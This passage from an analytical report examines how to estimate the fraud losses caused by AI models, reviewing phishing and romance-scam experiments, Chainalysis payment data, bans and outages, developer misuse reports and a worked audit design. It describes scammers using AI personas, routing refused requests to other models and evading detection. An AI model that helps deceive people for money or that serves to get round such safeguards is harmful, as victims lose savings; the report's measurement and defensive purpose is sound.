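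This describes how scammers used the model, and it is compatible with a small *R* or a large one. Gains of 20% each in reach, conversion and average loss could each fairly be called incremental, but together they would give an *R* of 1.73 and a caused share of 42%. A scam compound might instead use the time it saves to employ fewer workers, which would lower its costs without increasing its victims' losses. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know how many workers the compound had, and how many conversations each handled, before and after it adopted the tool.

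Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. The approach was introduced for cyberattacks, but in fraud, speed might mean completing more scams in a year, scale reaching more people, and depth taking more from each victim. These can overlap, since a worker who replies faster can also talk to more people. Counting the same gain twice would make *R* too high.

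Anthropic's definition uses the right comparison, but its investigators observe only what happened with AI. They judge, for example, that some attackers they caught ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That may well be right, but it is an expert opinion about what would have happened without AI, and it doesn't give a value for *R*.

### Experiments on AI-assisted fraud

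Experiments can help estimate what would have happened without the platform by giving similar people messages written with and without AI. Most of these experiments have measured clicks. In an early trial with 112 participants, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that people designed using a set of persuasion rules and 19–28% for generic phishing emails.

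A year later the gap had closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities, who expected marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for AI-written emails and 56% for AI-written emails that a person had improved. A journal published these results in June 2026, but the models date from 2024.

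For clicks, *R* in this trial is 4.5 if the fraudster would otherwise have sent ordinary phishing emails, and 1 if the fraudster would have hired an expert. The second figure is very uncertain because, with about 25 people in each group, the difference between the experts and the AI has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person.

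Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but profit is a poor guide to *R*. A scammer who takes $1,000 and cuts costs from $980 to nothing makes 50 times the profit without taking any more money from victims. Higher profits could still increase losses by attracting more scammers.

The largest of these trials, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by AI, and 24.2% for emails personalised by people. It made little difference whether a person or a model had written the generic emails.

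The right comparison depends on what a fraudster would do without AI. Suppose a fraudster can send 1,000 generic or AI-personalised emails a day but can personalise only 50 by hand. At these rates, the generic emails would produce 39 clicks, the hand-personalised ones 12 and the AI-personalised ones 100. Without AI, the fraudster would do best with generic emails, so *R* is 100/39, or about 2.6. If only 50 people were worth targeting, personalising by hand would produce 12 clicks and using AI only 5. AI could then save the fraudster time but wouldn't increase the number of clicks.

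Reuters (2025) and Heiding sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked. This test can't provide a value for *R* because it included no emails written without AI. The reporters had also chosen the nine emails that seemed most persuasive from several dozen, which may have raised the rate. Reuters cites a 5.8% success rate for the test emails that companies send their employees, but dividing 11% by 5.8% wouldn't give *R* either. The 11% is a share of older volunteers, who each received several emails, while the 5.8% is a share of emails sent to employees.

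For romance scams, trust is a more relevant outcome than clicks. In an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers each texted with two partners for seven days, without knowing that one was an AI agent. They trusted the AI partner more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

That gives an *R* of about 2.6 for installing an app, but the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. Real scam workers may have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. The volunteers also sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI partner, so some of its success may have come from drawing attention away from the human partner, whereas a real target doesn't normally talk to two competing scammers. The AI in the experiment also replaced the human entirely, while the insiders Gressel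 and colleagues interviewed mostly described workers using AI to help with their own conversations.

According to the same interviews, many insiders worked in compounds where trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. A simulation in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (November 2026) suggests that this may not last. AI sellers in an online marketplace tried to get AI buyers to pay in advance for goods. The buyers paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), and running both sides of all 1,200 cost at most $18. No humans took part, so the payment rate is weak evidence about *R*. The cost is more informative, although a marketplace chat is much shorter than a romance scam.

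The experiment closest to measuring losses appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, from the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator. More than 2,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investment opportunities, some of them scams. They put 22% more into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. But people may be less careful with imaginary money, and the task didn't measure whether AI helps scammers reach more people.

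The table shows the caused share that each result would imply if losses rose in the same proportion.

| Experiment | Outcome | AI compared with | *R* | Implied caused share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Clicks | Ordinary phishing | 4.5 | 78% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Clicks | Human experts | 1.0 | 0% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Clicks | Generic phishing | 2.6 | 61% |
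| Czybik and colleagues | Clicks | Emails personalised by hand | 0.4 | None |
| Gressel and colleagues | Installing an app | Newly trained people | 2.6 | 61% |
| OSC | Hypothetical investment | Conventional scams | 1.2 | 18% |

Losses may not rise in proportion to clicks or trust. A person who clicks still has to enter card details or send money, and the bank has to let the payment through. One volunteer in the Reuters test had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. The extra people who click on a personalised email may also be more cautious than those who click on anything. If these extra people were half as likely to pay, an *R* of 2.6 for clicks would become about 1.8 for losses, and the caused share would fall from 61% to 44%.

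Researchers have a good reason to end scam experiments before anyone pays. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious people found AI-written emails instead of sending them to real targets, because a direct test raised "substantial ethical concerns". An experiment that took people's savings would raise greater concerns, so evidence about real losses has to come from actual scams.

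### Chainalysis's comparison of scam operations

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, has compared the takings of real scam operations with and without visible cryptocurrency payments to AI vendors. Its head of cyber threat intelligence told a US Senate committee in January 2026 that operations with such payments had taken $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for those without (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). The vendors, often Chinese sellers on the messaging app Telegram, offered face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

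The first figure is 4.5 times the second. If *R* were 4.5, the tools would have caused 78% of the customers' takings. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets the comparison this way, describing "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, and larger ones may buy more tools.

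An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose large operations take $4 million each and small ones $400,000, and AI tools have no effect on either. If 80 of 170 large operations and 20 of 930 small ones buy the tools, the 100 buyers take $3.28 million on average and the 1,000 others take $724,000. The ratio of the two averages is again 4.5, although *R* is 1.

Chainalysis's results for other tools suggest that size explains much of the gap. By the same kind of comparison, scams that used phishing kits (ready-made software for building fake websites) were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. If these were values of *R*, each product would have caused more than 99% of its customers' takings. It is much more likely that professional gangs buy these products and amateurs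 don't.

Burns Koven argues that AI helps scammers manage more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. Operations linked to AI vendors had about nine times as many transfers a day on average and about nine times the median daily revenue. The amount per transfer therefore seems to have been similar, which suggests that the operations differed more in how many victims they reached than in how much each victim paid.

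The comparison could also understate the effect of AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools by ordinary means, which Chainalysis can't see. A compound that paid for ChatGPT with a bank card would be in the group without links to AI vendors.

Chainalysis could learn more from the dates of payments. Among operations with similar revenue and growth, it could check whether those that then paid an AI vendor for the first time grew faster than the others. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because an operation might buy AI tools when it was already planning to expand. Chainalysis also sells blockchain data and software to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that scams are growing and that blockchain records can explain them. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason for outsiders to repeat the comparison.

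### Outages, bans and safeguards

A platform can also estimate *R* from natural experiments, events that take its service away from some fraudsters or for a limited time. Interruptions to scams show up in payment data. According to Burns Koven, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022, even after Chainalysis adjusted for trend and season. But a holiday stops every part of a scam, while losing a chatbot would mainly affect the conversations, and the drop in payments might not appear for weeks.

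An outage is useful because the developer doesn't choose which fraudsters it affects. To measure its effect on losses, the developer would need daily or hourly payment totals from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and an estimate of how long victims usually take to pay. The effect would still be hard to detect. If a day-long outage cut losses by 5%, and daily losses normally varied by 20%, the developer would need about 125 such outages for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Scammers might also send their messages the next day instead.

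An outage also cuts off potential victims' access to the model. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to carry them out. The change in losses during an outage would therefore reflect the model's net effect. If the model normally prevents more losses than it causes, losses would rise during the outage, even if it greatly helps scammers.

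Banning an account takes the service away from a scammer but not from potential victims. Using payment details from the account's logs, the developer could ask a bank, exchange or blockchain analyst how much the scammer received before and after the ban. The developer would need the same data for similar scammers it hadn't banned. Otherwise it might mistake an ordinary decline for an effect of the ban, because scammers are easiest to catch when they are busiest. A scammer who changed wallets would seem to have stopped.

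Advertisers just below Meta's threshold for a ban could be a good comparison group for those just above it. Meta would ban an advertiser to whom its systems gave a 96% probability of fraud but not one at 94%, although the two are probably very similar. If Meta could get victims' losses for enough advertisers in both groups, the difference would show what the ban achieved. The result might not apply to advertisers far from the threshold.

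A developer can create a better experiment by introducing a safeguard in stages. Suppose it starts with Spanish. Losses among Spanish-speaking victims fall from $10 million to $8 million, while losses among English speakers fall from $20 million to $19 million. Without the safeguard, Spanish speakers' losses would probably also have fallen by 5%, to $9.5 million, so the safeguard seems to have prevented $1.5 million in losses. If it stopped only half of scammers' use of the model in Spanish, the total loss caused by that use could be about $3 million. To make these estimates, the developer needs data on losses by victims' language and date of first contact, which banks don't usually record.

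This calculation is wrong if scammers switch languages. Suppose $1 million of the English speakers' losses came from scammers who had previously targeted Spanish speakers. Without the safeguard, English speakers' losses would have fallen 10%, to $18 million. The same percentage fall would have left Spanish speakers' losses at $9 million. The safeguard would therefore have saved Spanish speakers $1 million and cost English speakers $1 million, preventing no losses overall.

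### Switching to another model

Fraudsters can also switch to another developer's model. Suppose a scammer takes $150,000 a year with one developer's model, $145,000 with the next best model, and $100,000 with no model at all. The first developer causes $5,000 of the loss, or 3%, while all developers together cause $50,000, or 33%.

A developer could use the smaller figure to argue that stricter safeguards would inconvenience honest users and hardly reduce fraud. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, and Scripps News describes malicious users who combined ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude or the Chinese model DeepSeek. When Telegram removed accounts belonging to Huione, a marketplace for scammers' suppliers, the suppliers carried on elsewhere, "largely uninterrupted" according to Burns Koven. Czybik and colleagues used only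 models running on their own computers, so no developer could have banned them.

But models aren't perfectly interchangeable. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that their bosses had forbidden Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A scammer who has to switch models may also lose time, pay more or get worse translations.

A developer's caused loss also depends on its competitors. If every other developer blocked the scammer, and no downloadable model was good enough, the first developer's caused loss would rise from $5,000 to $50,000 without any change to its own service. A low figure may therefore just mean that other companies' safeguards are equally weak. A developer should use its own figure to predict what its next ban will achieve, but a regulator considering a rule for every developer should use the industry's figure.

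Downloadable models limit what such a rule could achieve. If the scammer could take $130,000 with a model that runs on an ordinary computer, shutting scammers out of every commercial service would prevent at most $20,000 of the $150,000 loss. The industry still caused $50,000 of the loss if it includes the companies that released the downloadable models.

A developer could measure substitution by tracking how much scammers take after it bans them. Suppose 100 scammers each take $10,000 a month before a ban. Afterwards, 80 resume at $9,000 a month and 20 seem to stop, so their combined monthly takings fall from $1 million to $720,000. If similar scammers who weren't banned took as much as before, the platform caused at most 28% of the original losses, since some of the 20 may only have changed wallets. Other developers could then search their logs for wallet addresses and phrases the 80 scammers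 use. If 60 of the scammers turned up on other AI services, most of the remaining loss would still involve AI, and only a wider shutdown would show how much of it AI had caused.

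## What AI developers' misuse reports can support

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish reports on people who used their AI models for crime, espionage or propaganda. These reports are among the best public evidence of what fraudsters do with AI. But they are mainly meant to help other companies and governments recognise misuse, and few of their numbers can be used to estimate losses.

### How the companies choose cases

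Anthropic calls the cases in its September 2026 report its "most notable and novel" and warns that they aren't typical misuse. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, but that count includes hackers and propagandists as well as scammers, and it depends on what the company chose to publish. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients. Mandiant sees the victims' side of an attack, but only for organisations that hire it. The tracker's three sources are so different that they have no common denominator for calculating a rate.

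Cases chosen this way can prove that a kind of misuse exists and explain how it works. They can't show how common it is, and an average loss calculated from them would probably be too high, because developers tend to report large and unusual operations.

Most of the reports give no loss figure. OpenAI listed the loss in its July 2026 Cambodian case as unknown. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives enough information for a rough estimate of the losses from a romance scam, in which scammers advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men and then charged them for a series of "missions". OpenAI estimated that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, and the scammers' messages suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 and "thousands" means $2,000 to $9,000, victims lost between $60,000 and $270,000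 a month in total, or an average of between $67 and $1,350 each.

OpenAI couldn't verify the scammers' figures, which workers may exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI also seems to have converted one demand incorrectly, giving 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000 when it was worth about $1,200. An estimate of total losses that used the wrong figure as the average loss would be about ten times too high.

The logs in this case probably held better evidence than OpenAI published. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim, the state of the conversation and a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. Adding up these hoped-for amounts would overstate the loss. But a series of such reports could show what share of the people listed went on to pay, a conversion rate that an AI developer normally can't observe.

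Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, January 2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026), nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. The totals cover every kind of violation. The note beside the first figure mentions only breaches of the usage policy, while the later notes add the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude. If Anthropic began counting bans for these other violations only after the first report, part of the growth comes from the change in definition.

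As with fake accounts on Facebook, a few operators who create accounts automatically can inflate the total number of banned accounts. Anthropic found that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The number of successful appeals doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025.

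### OpenAI's three-to-one claim

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. It has worded the comparison in at least three ways. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, from the week before, describes three *people* protecting themselves for every *attempt* by a scammer. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025), an account of an OpenAI event, compares *interactions* with attempts and omits "up to".

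The ratio of scam checking to scamming can depend heavily on whether it counts messages or people. Suppose 100 scammers each send ChatGPT 500 messages a month, while 150,000 other people each ask it once whether something is a scam. The ratio is three to one if it counts messages and 1,500 to one if it counts people.

To interpret the claim, a reader would need to know:

- whether OpenAI counted messages, conversations, accounts or people
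- which months and countries the estimate covers
- what counts as using ChatGPT "for scams", and whether that includes requests it refused
- what share of the uses on each side OpenAI detects, and how many it counts by mistake
- whether "up to three" is the highest of several monthly results or the top of a range of uncertainty

The newsletter reports about 15 million messages a month that ask about possible scams. If the ratio also counts messages, scammers sent at least 5 million a month. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or about 75 billion a month. Those 5 million messages would be roughly one in 15,000. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's ratio may count something other than messages.

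Detection matters as much as the unit. If OpenAI finds only part of the activity on each side,

true ratio = measured ratio × (share of scam use detected / share of scam checks detected)

The table assumes that OpenAI finds all 15 million scam checks and that 5 million scam messages are the ones it detected.

| Share of scam use that OpenAI detects | True number of scam messages a month | Scam checks per scam message |
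|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 million | 3 |
| 50% | 10 million | 1.5 |
| 33% | 15 million | 1 |
| 10% | 50 million | 0.3 |

If OpenAI missed half the scam use, the true ratio of scam checks to scam use would be 1.5, and if it missed more than two-thirds, scammers would be using ChatGPT more often than people checking for scams. The ratio would stay at three if OpenAI missed the same share of scam checks, but it probably misses more of the scam use. A request like "Does this look like a scam?" is easier to classify than a scammer's request for a translation, and OpenAI acknowledges that a meaningful share of harmful activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent. Some of the scam checks may also come from scammers testing their own messages.

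Even a perfectly measured ratio would not compare harm done with harm prevented, because one scammer's message can reach many people. In one operation, scammers used ChatGPT to write text messages that they sent in bulk to American phones. If a text went to 10,000 people and three of them asked ChatGPT about it, the ratio would be three to one even though the other 9,997 had not asked. The same scammers invited people into WhatsApp groups where about six fake investors discussed their profits. They translated the discussion from Chinese in one block, so they could deceive everyone in the group with a single request.

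In a romance scam, a worker may send ChatGPT hundreds of requests about one victim. Many people who ask ChatGPT whether a message might be a scam are already suspicious and wouldn't have paid anyway. To estimate how much money its answers save, OpenAI would have to find out how many of these people would have paid without them, perhaps by surveying a random sample a few weeks later.

### A prevalence estimate with a denominator

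Later in October 2025, OpenAI published much more usable figures on a different subject. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of mental distress:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
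| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Because the denominator is clear, anyone can turn these shares into numbers of people. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by July 2025, according to United Nations University, so 0.15% is more than a million people a week. Multiplying that by 52 would overstate the yearly total, since many people would be counted in several weeks.

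OpenAI doesn't give the sample size, margin of error or classifier error rates for these estimates. It acknowledges that false positives are a problem when a condition is rare, but doesn't say whether it corrected the published shares for them. For suicide, the users' column counts only explicit signs, while the messages' column also includes implicit ones. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's responses, so this doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI identified users in distress. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve.

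A comparable statement about fraud would be that in a given week, some percentage of active accounts used ChatGPT to deceive people for money. That is harder to measure because scammers hide what they are doing and people in distress often don't. But OpenAI already has much of what it would need. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations by topic, using an automated system designed to protect users' privacy. OpenAI could add fraud as a category, but the system would have to look at an account's whole history instead of one conversation at a time.

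### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined the largest published set of AI misuse cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts for cyber misuse too, but selected these because it had enough detail to classify what their users did. Guru and colleagues matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and scored its risk from 0 to 100.

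Anthropic's score adds together the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who built working malware and never used it could still score highly. A loss estimate multiplies its factors, so an attack with no victims has a loss of zero. Adding the factors makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means that nobody can convert the scores into money. Guru and colleagues also state that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

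The main finding is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses of AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose that in each half-year 1,000 accounts are at medium risk or above and 2,000 are at low risk. In the first half, Anthropic catches and selects 10% of both groups, so the sample has 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, and the riskier share is 33%. In the second half, it catches and selects 25% of the riskier group and still 10% of the other. The sample then has 250 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, so the riskier share is 56%, even though users haven't changed.

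Another possible explanation is that investigators recorded more about each account in the second half, but this looks less likely because the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Anthropic could separate a change in users from a change in detection by running its current detectors on stored traffic from both periods and scoring a random sample of the accounts they flag.

The same caution applies to the study's other trends. Phishing among the sampled accounts fell by 8.6% between the two halves, but that doesn't mean fewer phishers used Claude. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which may be true but can't be inferred from a sample selected for its detail.

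Selection can also affect comparisons within the sample. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Long programming sessions may leave more detail than short chats, which would make those accounts more likely to qualify. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic treats this as a sign that AI is narrowing the gap between them. But a beginner who gave up after two requests would have left too little detail to be included in the study.

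The study provides reliable minimums. At least 560 accounts used Claude to develop malware, and at least 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. If Anthropic published a similar study of scammers, it could report a minimum number who had pasted in a victim's messages or written payment instructions. That would show which accounts were worth tracing to victims, but not what share of all scammers they represented.

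### Anthropic's dating-app case

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a fraud case with an unusually good count of the people reached. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude, and the rest belonged to gig workers who handled video calls and other tasks Claude couldn't do. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person.

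Users paid for the conversations by buying coins to refill an allowance that messages and matches used up. Anthropic doesn't say how many people paid or how much. The table shows the loss for the two weeks if 2% to 10% of the 25,000 paid $20 to $200 each. These percentages and dollar amounts are invented.

| | $20 each | $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% pay (500 people) | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% pay (2,500 people) | $50,000 | $500,000 |

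The highest result is 50 times the lowest, even though the number of people reached is fairly well known. If the apps' income was steady, multiplying by 26 would give an annual loss of between $260,000 and $13 million. Multiplying the 25,000 people by 26 would be wrong, because some of them probably used the apps for months.

Apple and Google could replace the invented inputs with real figures for coins bought through their app stores. Anthropic has given both companies the names under which the studio published its apps, so each could add up the sales and subtract refunds. But the apps also contained a browser that could send users to outside payment processors, which have the records of the remaining payments. The studio could switch this browser off while Apple or Google reviewed an app. The banks that issued the users' cards would have records of card payments by either route, but an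 investigator would have to collect them from many banks.

Nearly all the money from the apps would count as involved loss. If matches were random, a user with five matches would have about a one in 1,000 chance of meeting no AI persona. The caused loss could be much smaller, since the studio might otherwise have used another model or hired more people.

Anthropic could use its own logs to narrow the range, because the users paid partly by the message. Suppose the apps allowed 50 free messages and charged 10 cents for each one after that. If 2,000 people sent 300 messages each during the two weeks, they would have spent 2,000 × 250 × $0.10 = $50,000. An investigator could find the real prices by installing the apps, and Anthropic could count each user's messages if its logs distinguish between users.

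A sampling audit could easily have missed this case. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the charges nor the false advertising was visible in any conversation. A reviewer would have needed to see that thousands of personas belonged to the same business and then look at how it advertised them.

### What a developer's logs leave out

The studio reached Claude through resellers, who buy access to a model and pass on other people's requests. Because of resellers, accounts don't match users one to one. One biology researcher in Anthropic's report shared an account with more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, while Alibaba's operators had thousands of accounts between them. A developer that counts fraudulent accounts could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the number of fraudsters.

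Sometimes users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. A scammer among those customers would have honestly told the police that he had used Kimi. Xanthorox's sellers promoted it as a private AI model for crime, but it ran on commercial and open-source models, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. Criminals also steal and resell API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so their requests can appear under an honest company's account. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks.

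Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. A later audit can't sample this traffic, which may differ from the rest. Suppose a developer doesn't keep 20% of its traffic, and 0.1% of the rest is fraudulent. The overall prevalence is 0.1% if fraud is equally common in the traffic it doesn't keep, but 0.28% if fraud is ten times as common there. The developer could reduce this uncertainty by running a classifier as requests arrive and storing only the number it flags, although nobody could check those flags afterwards.

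When an operation uses several developers' models, each developer sees only part of the evidence. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its gig workers, and a third to make profile pictures. Anthropic also found a research platform that automatically sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse them. A fraudster could do the same, so a developer shouldn't assume that a refusal prevented a loss. Nobody can add up the operations that different developers report either, because the same people may be behind more than one. OpenAI discovered that a propaganda operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to people OpenAI had banned a year earlier.

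Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave no logs with a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic learned of the cases they know about because the same people also used ChatGPT or Claude. A Chinese propaganda operation, for instance, used locally installed models, and OpenAI learned of this only because someone involved asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Fraudsters who use only downloaded models would appear in neither company's reports. When police raid scam compounds, they could fill some of this gap by recording which models are on a random sample of the computers and which AI services the workers had used.

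Without such evidence, a developer could mistake scammers' move to downloaded models for a fall in fraud. A sampling audit would find fewer scammers on its service even if their victims lost as much as before.

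## A loss estimate for an AI model, worked through

A developer can't measure fraud that has moved to downloaded models, but it can estimate the losses from fraud that passes through its own service. In the invented example that follows, an AI developer has 100 million active accounts in a month, and fraudsters use 0.02% of them. Each fraudulent account reaches 50 people, of whom 0.5% lose $4,000 on average. The involved loss is

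100,000,000 × 0.0002 × 50 × 0.005 × $4,000 = $20 million a month

from 20,000 accounts and 5,000 victims. At the start, the developer knows only the first of these numbers. Finding the others takes about 1,600 hours, or ten people working for a month.

| Step | Who does the work | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the sampled accounts | Developer | 1,200 | 20,000 fraudulent accounts |
| Count the people they reached | Developer, with a check by a messaging service | 100 | 50 per account |
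| Extract identifiers | Developer | 60 | 120 accounts that partners can trace |
| Find victims and payments | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and messaging services | 240 | 0.5% of people lose $4,000 on average |

The other steps need statisticians and lawyers but hardly any reviewers.

### Stating the quantity and drawing the sample

The developer decides to estimate the involved loss of money, before refunds, from completed frauds of every kind. The estimate covers victims whom fraudsters first contacted in March 2026 and deceived with the model's help, and it counts their payments through September. Grouping victims by date of first contact prevents a six-month romance scam from entering six monthly totals.

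Two investigators can test this definition by applying it separately to 20 old cases. If they disagree, the definition needs another clause. The Cambodian scammers whom OpenAI banned, for instance, also used ChatGPT to draft internal announcements and record workers' debts and fines. The developer in the example leaves out accounts that did only such office work.

At a prevalence of 0.02%, a simple random sample would need about 480,000 accounts to get a margin of error of ±20%. The developer instead uses its fraud classifier to divide accounts into three groups and examines 72,000 accounts.

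| Classifier's score | Accounts | Examined | Found to be fraudulent | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 2,000 | 240 | 12,000 |
| Medium | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Low | 97,900,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 1,958 |
| All | 100,000,000 | 72,000 | 301 | 19,958 |

The one fraudulent account found in the low-score group represents almost 2,000 others. Allowing for chance, the group could contain between about 50 and 11,000 fraudulent accounts.

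The developer can do this step without a partner, and it can check the sample against its own count of banned accounts. If it banned 9,000 accounts for fraud in March but the weighted sample gives an estimate of 5,000, there is probably a mistake in the list of accounts or in the weights.

### Labelling accounts without reading everyone's conversations

Nearly all of the 72,000 accounts belong to people who have nothing to do with fraud. Having staff read their conversations would be intrusive, and even five minutes per account would take 6,000 hours. The developer therefore has a language model read each account's history, and it marks 900 accounts for possible fraud. Two reviewers then read each marked account independently. Each reviewer spends 40 minutes per account, for a total of 1,200 hours.

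Anthropic has a system for studying conversations in bulk. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model describes each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

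Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost an estimated $48.81. At that rate, the example's sample would cost about $1,050, assuming 30 conversations per account. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations, it assigned them to broad topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio's ordinary research mode is a poor way to measure fraud, however, because a rare scam may be in one of the small groups that it drops. The sizes of the remaining groups are also unreliable. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence. It also advises letting the model answer that it found nothing notable, since a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when there is none.

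When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic has found coordinated abuse this way that no single conversation revealed, such as a network of accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines. A fraud audit needs this mode because reviewers have to see which conversations belong to the same account.

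Research and safety investigations also have different rules on who may read conversations. For research, Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that employees get no access to raw conversations. In safety investigations, designated staff may read conversations flagged by the company's systems. Under similar rules, reviewers in the example could read conversations from the 900 marked accounts but not from the other 71,100.

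This protects innocent users but leaves nobody to check what the model missed. Reading a few thousand more accounts wouldn't help much, because even if 3,000 low-score accounts showed no fraud, that group could still contain 98,000 fraudulent ones. A better test would mix in 100 accounts that police or other companies have already identified as fraudulent. If the model misses 20 of them, the developer should raise its estimate from 20,000 fraudulent accounts to 25,000. Even that may be too low, since known scammers are probably easier to recognise. The test should include accounts used only to translate messages, because Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material.

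The developer also needs to check whether different people apply the labels in the same way. For the marketplace scam simulation in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, one person labelled 100 conversations without seeing the automated labels and agreed with 92% of them. The disagreements exposed gaps in the labelling rules. Squire, who ran the study, fixed them, and a second person then labelled 30 of the conversations and agreed with the first on all of them. Neither sample included any of the five conversations labelled inconclusive, so that label remained untested. A fraud audit could miss a rare type of scam in the same way.

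### Protecting the people in the sample

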